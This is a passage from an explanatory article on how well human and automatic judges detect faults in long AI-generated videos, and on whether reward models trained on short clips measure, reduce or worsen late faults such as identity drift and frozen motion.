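| Background consistency | unrelated landscape put behind the subject | 95.0% | 98.9% (GPT-5) |
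| Object integrity | an object erased | 86.6% | 76.0% (CLIPScore) |
| Colour | an object recoloured | 96.8% | 84.3% (GPT-5) |
| Dynamics degree | replaced by a still frame | 95.9% | 52.7% (Qwen3-VL, from descriptions) |
| Comprehensiveness | removed | 84.7% | 57.4% (CLIPScore) |
| Spatial relationship | mirrored | 88.2% | 59.7% (GPT-5) |
| Temporal flow | moved elsewhere in the video | 86.6% | 55.6% (Qwen3-VL, from descriptions) |

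People did better than every automatic judge on nine of the ten qualities. Their lead on technical quality and object integrity was small enough that chance could explain it. On the last four qualities in the table, they led by 27 to 43 points.

The result for still clips matters most for long generated video because these clips are the closest in the test to stalled motion. People almost always noticed that the action had stopped, while the automatic judges performed close to chance or worse. This is partly because GPT-5 can't take in all the frames of a 19-minute video, so it received only the middle frame of each scene. The still clips were made by repeating a clip's middle frame, so the still and moving versions would have looked nearly the same to GPT-5.

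However, a judge with no useful information should be right about half the time, and GPT-5 was right only 35.3% of the time when working from frames. It chose the still version almost twice as often as the moving one. GPT-5-mini did the same, and both models also favoured the still version when working from descriptions. Qwen3-VL was not limited to one frame per scene, but it still scored exactly 50% from frames. Judges may therefore need more frames, but more frames alone may not be enough.

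### What happens as the videos get longer

Matsuda and colleagues sorted the pairs by duration and checked whether accuracy fell as the videos got longer. They call the decline only a general tendency, because the p-values averaged over all judges and qualities are not statistically significant. Averaging p-values is a poor test. Of the 80 combinations of judge and quality, 36 show a significant decline and two a significant rise. Chance would produce about two significant declines. The judges all saw the same videos, so the 80 results are not independent, but chance is still unlikely to explain 36 declines.

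People's accuracy also fell significantly as videos got longer on five of the ten qualities, including still clips and mirrored ones, although the paper describes human performance as relatively stable. These correlations measure how consistently accuracy fell, not by how much, so people may still have been right most of the time about the longest videos.

It is also unclear whether length itself caused the decline. Damage to five clips affects a quarter of a 20-clip video but only one fiftieth of a 250-clip video, so the longer videos were also proportionally less damaged. A judge that samples frames can miss the damage altogether. VideoScore accepts at most 48 frames. If it receives one frame from each of 48 randomly chosen clips in a 480-clip video, it misses all five damaged clips about 59% of the time.

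Drift would be different because it persists. If a face changes at second 20 and stays changed, the changed face takes up a larger share of a longer video, so a judge that samples frames should have more chances to detect the change, provided at least one sampled frame comes from before it.

### How far these results apply to drift

People's accuracy in SLVMEval, 84.7% to 96.8%, is probably higher than it would be on an ordinary set of damaged videos. Matsuda and colleagues began with 4,239 pairs and kept 2,472. They removed a pair if any of its five crowd workers said the damage had failed, or if "clearly succeeded" did not get more votes than "partly succeeded". For erased objects, only 27% of the pairs remained. The workers chose the better video and then rated the damage on the same screen, so the remaining pairs were ones the same workers had found easy. This filtering suits the paper's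 purpose, which was to check whether software can do what people find easy, but it means the accuracy range is not an estimate of how often people notice faults in long videos.

The workers probably didn't watch most of the videos in full either. Matsuda and colleagues paid 408,520 yen for 3,793 tasks, or about 108 yen each, which they set to exceed Japan's average minimum wage for the time they expected a task to take. At that wage, a little over 1,000 yen an hour, 108 yen covers about six minutes. Workers saw both videos side by side, could jump to any point, and knew which quality to look for. In the test with removed clips, the damaged video was also shorter, so workers could have identified it by comparing running times.

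The damage was abrupt and often extreme. The change listed as reduced contrast also inverted the brightness, turning light areas dark. It began at a clip boundary, and the video returned to normal afterwards. None of the ten qualities involves a person's face slowly becoming someone else's, or a video repeating itself. The background test comes closest to scene degradation, but a beach that suddenly appears behind a man in an office is much easier to notice than a wall that takes a minute to change colour. GPT-5's 98.9% on that test therefore doesn't show that it would notice gradual changes.

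Matsuda and colleagues checked whether results on artificially damaged videos carry over to generated ones. They ranked the automatic judges twice on clips a few seconds long, once on real clips against damaged ones and once on real clips against generated ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.83. The check covered only how well the video matched its text, and clips that short leave little time for drift.

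SLVMEval also did not include VBench's consistency scores or any endpoint measure among its eight judges, so it does not directly test the metrics that most long-video papers report. For identity drift, the most relevant result is still the correlation of 0.47 between software and annotators on character consistency in LoCoT2V-Bench. Squaring it gives 0.22, so the software's scores accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the annotators' scores.

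## Training video models on preferences collected from short clips

Developers also use automatic scores to train the generators. They first train a reward model on human judgements, then train the generator to make videos that the reward model scores highly. In *Video Generation Models*, a survey of such training, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe reliable supervision of how videos change over time as scarce and expensive. Developers therefore rely on learned scores, even though these may be biased.

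A reward model trained on judgments of short clips can't learn how much people mind a face that changes after forty seconds, because the judges never saw that happen. VideoScore, for example, takes at most 48 frames, which is three seconds of video at 16 frames a second. A developer can cover a longer video by spacing the frames further apart, but VideoScore learned from ratings of short videos.

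Reward models also influence which methods look successful. *Semantically Aligned KV Cache Compression for Efficient Agentic Autoregressive Video Generation* (Huang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) used the reward model VisionReward alongside VBench in an evaluation that covered videos of 5, 30 and 60 seconds.

Three claims about rewards based on short clips are easy to confuse: that they don't measure late faults, that training on them doesn't reduce late faults, and that training on them makes late faults worse. The evidence for each is quite different.

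### Adding up short windows

To score a long video with a short-clip reward model, a developer can cut the video into windows, score each one and add up the results:

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(w_i),$$

where $r(w_i)$ is the score of window $i$. Each term depends on a single window, so nothing in $R$ compares the face at second 3 with the face at second 58.

A hypothetical one-minute video is scored in twelve five-second windows, each worth one point if nothing looks wrong. A face's resemblance to its original is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and a change in the face lowers a window's score only if the resemblance falls by more than 0.1 within that window. If the resemblance of a woman's face falls by 0.05 from each window to the next, it has fallen by 0.55 by the last one, and she looks like someone else. Every window still earns its point, so $R$ is 12, the same as if her face had never changed.

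If her face instead loses the whole 0.55 at once, just after the start of window 7, that window scores 0 and $R$ is 11. Both videos end with the same wrong face, but training on $R$ would favour the slow change, which viewers are also more likely to miss.

Overlapping windows would catch a jump that falls exactly between two windows, but not the slow change, because any five-second window contains only five seconds of it. Looping can also go undetected, since the order of the windows doesn't affect the sum and a video that repeats its first window twelve times can score 12 if the joins fall between windows.

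Some late faults do lower $R$. If the picture is blurry or the river has stopped in window 10, a reward model that recognises the problem will give that window a low score. These faults go unpenalised only if the developer scores just the first five seconds. If the prompt asks for a red jacket, a reward for following the prompt can also penalise an orange one in window 12 without comparing it with window 1. But few prompts describe a face in enough detail for the same check to work on faces.

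Lu and colleagues provide an example of how little a good window can reveal. They had a vision-language model rate seconds 55 to 60 of one-minute videos, while the people in their user study judged consistency over whole videos.

| Model | Visual quality of the last 5 s, software (1–5) | Consistency of the whole video, people (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Forcing | 4.82 | 3.60 |
| LongLive | 4.79 | 2.79 |
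| CausVid | 4.66 | 1.81 |
| Self-Forcing | 3.89 | 1.19 |

The software and the human raters ranked the models in the same order, but the software scored CausVid's last five seconds almost as high as Reward Forcing's, while people rated CausVid's consistency far lower. The software may have penalized flaws too lightly, and the two tests measured different things. But a person who saw only those five seconds of a CausVid video might also have found little wrong.

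### Comparing distant windows

A developer can add a term that compares each later window with the first:

$$R'=\sum_{i=1}^{12} r(w_i)+\lambda\sum_{i=2}^{12}s(w_1,w_i).$$

Here $s$ is the measured resemblance between two windows and $\lambda$ is the weight of the comparison. Real movement lowers $s$ a little, because the software measures less resemblance when a woman turns her head. Suppose that movement lowers $s$ by 0.05 in every window after the first, and that $\lambda$ is 1.

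| Video | Sum over windows | Comparison with the first window | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face stays the same, woman moves | 12 | 10.45 | 22.45 |
| Face changes slowly | 12 | 7.15 | 19.15 |
| Face changes at once in window 7 | 11 | 7.15 | 18.15 |
| Picture is frozen | 12 | 11 | 23 |

The comparison distinguishes the video in which the woman stays the same from the one in which she slowly changes. But the frozen video now has the highest total, which is also a weakness of VBench's consistency scores.

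Rewarding motion within each window helps. If a frozen window earns only half a point, the frozen video's total falls to 17. However, the frozen video loses 6 points for its lack of motion and gains $0.55\lambda$ from the comparison, so it scores higher again once $\lambda$ exceeds about 11.

A reward can encourage stillness even without such a comparison. In *Astrolabe*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for picture quality alone, and its videos collapsed into static frames. The picture score rose from 9.48 to 10.92 while the motion score fell from 1.69 to 1.58. Adding rewards for motion and for following the prompt prevented the collapse, and both scores ended above their starting values.

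### What three methods reward

In Reward Forcing, the generator learns to imitate a slower teacher model, and clips with better motion count for more. Each clip's weight is proportional to

$$e^{r/\beta},$$

where $r$ is a motion score from VideoAlign, a reward model, and $\beta$ controls how much the score matters. Lu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1/2, so a clip that scores one point higher counts about 7.4 times as much. The training clips are five seconds long, and the reward never covers anything later.

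Astrolabe can apply its reward to later parts of a video. The model generates the earlier part once, then makes 24 continuations from it. Training makes continuations with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The reward covers only the new window, and the paper does not give the window's length in seconds.

The reward has three parts: picture quality, motion and fidelity to the prompt. For picture quality, Zhang, Xue and colleagues average only the best 30% of frames, so that brief motion blur doesn't count against a good clip. This is sensible, but the other 70% could get worse without affecting the picture-quality score. VideoAlign scores motion from a greyscale copy of the clip, which removes any colour shift, but the other two parts still use colour.

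If the woman's face has already changed in the shared earlier part, all 24 continuations start with the wrong face, and subtracting the average score removes any penalty they share. Comparing each continuation with the opening could still help, because those that moved her face further from the original would score below the average. Astrolabe's reward doesn't include this comparison. The researchers acknowledge that current reward models are weak on minute-long videos, and that their method can't correct errors over time that the reward model doesn't penalise.

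In *Self-Forcing++*, Cui, Wu and colleagues rely mainly on a short-video teacher. They have the model generate a long video, then use the teacher to correct segments sampled from it, including later ones. They report videos of up to 4 minutes and 15 seconds.

A third-party summary of *Self-Forcing++* describes an additional reward, based on optical flow between neighbouring frames, that discourages sudden spikes in motion. This is useful against objects that abruptly appear or disappear. It is much less suited to identity drift, because a change in a face over 50 seconds at 16 frames a second is spread over 800 frames. A still video has no spikes either, so something else is needed to keep the picture moving.

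| | Reward Forcing | Astrolabe | *Self-Forcing++* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reward covers | a five-second clip | one window of a longer video | motion between neighbouring frames |
| What it rewards | motion quality | picture quality, motion and fidelity to the prompt | smooth motion |
| Effect on motion in long videos | dynamic degree rose from 43.75 to 64.06 | motion score rose by 0.09 to 0.16 | no separate result |
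| Effect on consistency in long videos | background consistency fell from 95.85 to 95.07 | changed by 0.25 points or less | no separate result |
| Human test of the reward's effect at full length | finished model only | none reported | none in the summary |

### Whether late faults become less common

Feedback on short windows can apparently reduce some late faults if the windows come from late in the video. The best evidence comes from *Self-Forcing++*, whose teacher can also evaluate only about five seconds at a time, although it is not a reward model. The summary lists these automatic scores for 50-second videos.

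| Where the teacher gave feedback | Dynamic degree | Visual stability |
|---|---|---|
| Within the short training window (Self-Forcing) | 34.35 | 40.12 |
| Within a ten-second range | 35.91 | 50.78 |
| Throughout a long video, more often near the start | 45.66 | 86.25 |
| Throughout a long video, equally often | 55.36 | 90.94 |

Doubling the range to ten seconds helped only a little, but sampling windows from the whole video helped a great deal. The teacher's feedback was still on short windows, so the larger gains probably came from where in the video those windows were. The versions may also differ in other ways, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, not human viewers, gave the visual stability scores. The results provide little evidence about whether objects keep their identity. According to the summary, objects hidden for a long time can still drift.

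Astrolabe's results are closer to what the sum over windows would predict. In 60-second videos, aesthetic scores rose by 0.86 to 1.17 points for all three models the researchers trained, and consistency scores hardly changed.

| Model | Consistency before | Consistency after |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Forcing | 95.74 | 95.98 |
| LongLive | 96.05 | 96.16 |
| Causal-Forcing | 95.88 | 95.63 |

The videos improved on a quality visible in a single frame but showed no clear change on one that requires comparing frames. This is suggestive, but automatic consistency scores can miss identity drift, and differences this small could hide a real improvement.

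Picture quality and motion also improved, as judged by the same measures that Astrolabe had used as rewards. This shows that the training worked as intended, but it is weak evidence that viewers would prefer the longer videos, because a model can learn to satisfy a reward without improving in the way its developers wanted.

### Whether better beginnings lead to better endings

A reward trained on short clips might reduce drift even though it doesn't measure late faults, because if each piece of a video contains less error, there is less to accumulate.

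A simple model shows when this works. Let each window add an error $b$, and let the model multiply the error it inherits by $a$. After $n$ windows, the total error is

$$e_n=b\left(1+a+a^2+\dots+a^{n-1}\right).$$

If $a$ is 1.2, the error after twelve windows is about $39.6b$. Halving the error added in each window reduces this to $19.8b$, so the reply is correct in principle. But lowering $a$ to 1 instead, so that the model passes errors on without enlarging them, reduces the total to $12b$. The first window has an error of $b$ whatever $a$ is, so a reward that covers only that window gives no direct information about $a$.

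Feedback on later windows can affect both numbers, because the model has to continue from a picture that already contains errors. The reply also depends on the reward measuring the kind of error that accumulates. For example, a reward for sharp pictures may not stop a nose from getting slightly narrower in every window.

Zhang, Xue and colleagues say that improvements learned on short videos carry over to longer ones. Their scores support this, since the trained models did better at both lengths. But if the training also slowed the build-up of errors, the improvement should be larger in the longer videos.

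| Model | Gain in picture score, short videos | Gain in picture score, 30 s | Gain in motion score, short videos | Gain in motion score, 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Forcing | 1.36 | 1.26 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| LongLive | 1.65 | 1.46 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Causal-Forcing | 1.36 | 1.24 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The gain in picture score was slightly smaller at 30 seconds than at the shorter length for all three models, which suggests a fairly constant improvement rather than slower degradation. The gain in motion score was larger at 30 seconds for two of the three. Different prompts at the two lengths could explain either pattern.

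A test on 60-second videos is more favourable to the reply. Software measured how well each ten-second stretch matched its prompt. Averaged over the three models, training raised this score by 0.05 in the first 30 seconds and by 0.35 in the last 30. Before training, the score fell by 2.5 to 5.2 points between the first and last ten seconds, so the improvement is small by comparison.

Astrolabe also includes a training stage that applies rewards to windows from long videos. The paper does not make clear how much this stage contributed to each result, so the later gains may not come only from better short clips.

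### Whether the training makes drift worse

A reward for motion could increase drift, because a scene that changes more gives the model more chances to make mistakes. Lu and colleagues tested their method without the reward and with it at different values of $\beta$, where a smaller $\beta$ makes the reward stronger. They measured drift as the standard deviation of picture quality across the 30 two-second segments of a one-minute video, so a lower score is better.

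| Reward setting | Dynamic degree | Background consistency | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 43.75 | 95.85 | 1.77 |
| β = 1 | 54.68 | 95.14 | 2.63 |
| β = 2/3 | 60.93 | 95.02 | 1.91 |
| β = 1/2, the chosen setting | 64.06 | 95.07 | 2.51 |
| β = 1/3 | 58.59 | 94.94 | 2.02 |
| β = 1/5 | 94.53 | 92.40 | 3.13 |

Every version with a reward drifted more than the version without one, by about 42% at the chosen setting. This is the clearest sign in these studies that a short-clip reward can worsen faults that appear late in a video.

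The evidence is still far from conclusive. Drift does not rise steadily with reward strength, and the weakest reward produced more drift than three of the stronger ones, so much of the variation may be chance. The measure may also count legitimate movement as drift, since the picture-quality score can change when a camera travels from a bright street into a dark shop.

The reward also reduced another late fault, lack of motion, since the videos made without it moved much less. A viewer might gladly accept slightly less stable picture quality if it means a dog keeps walking. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and expressiveness, and a single score for "long-video quality" can hide which of the two a developer has favored.

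Finding out whether viewers would notice more drift after reward training requires people to compare videos from the same model before and after that training. Lu and colleagues' user study compared the finished model with three others, so it can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the model's slowly changing anchor frame. Astrolabe's published comparisons consist of automatic scores and example videos.

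The same design would work for comparing a model before and after reward training. One group of judges would watch the first five seconds of each video and another would watch the whole minute, with separate questions about faces and motion. If judges preferred the trained version at five seconds but reported more often that faces changed in it at sixty, the training would have improved the short clips but made the longer videos worse.
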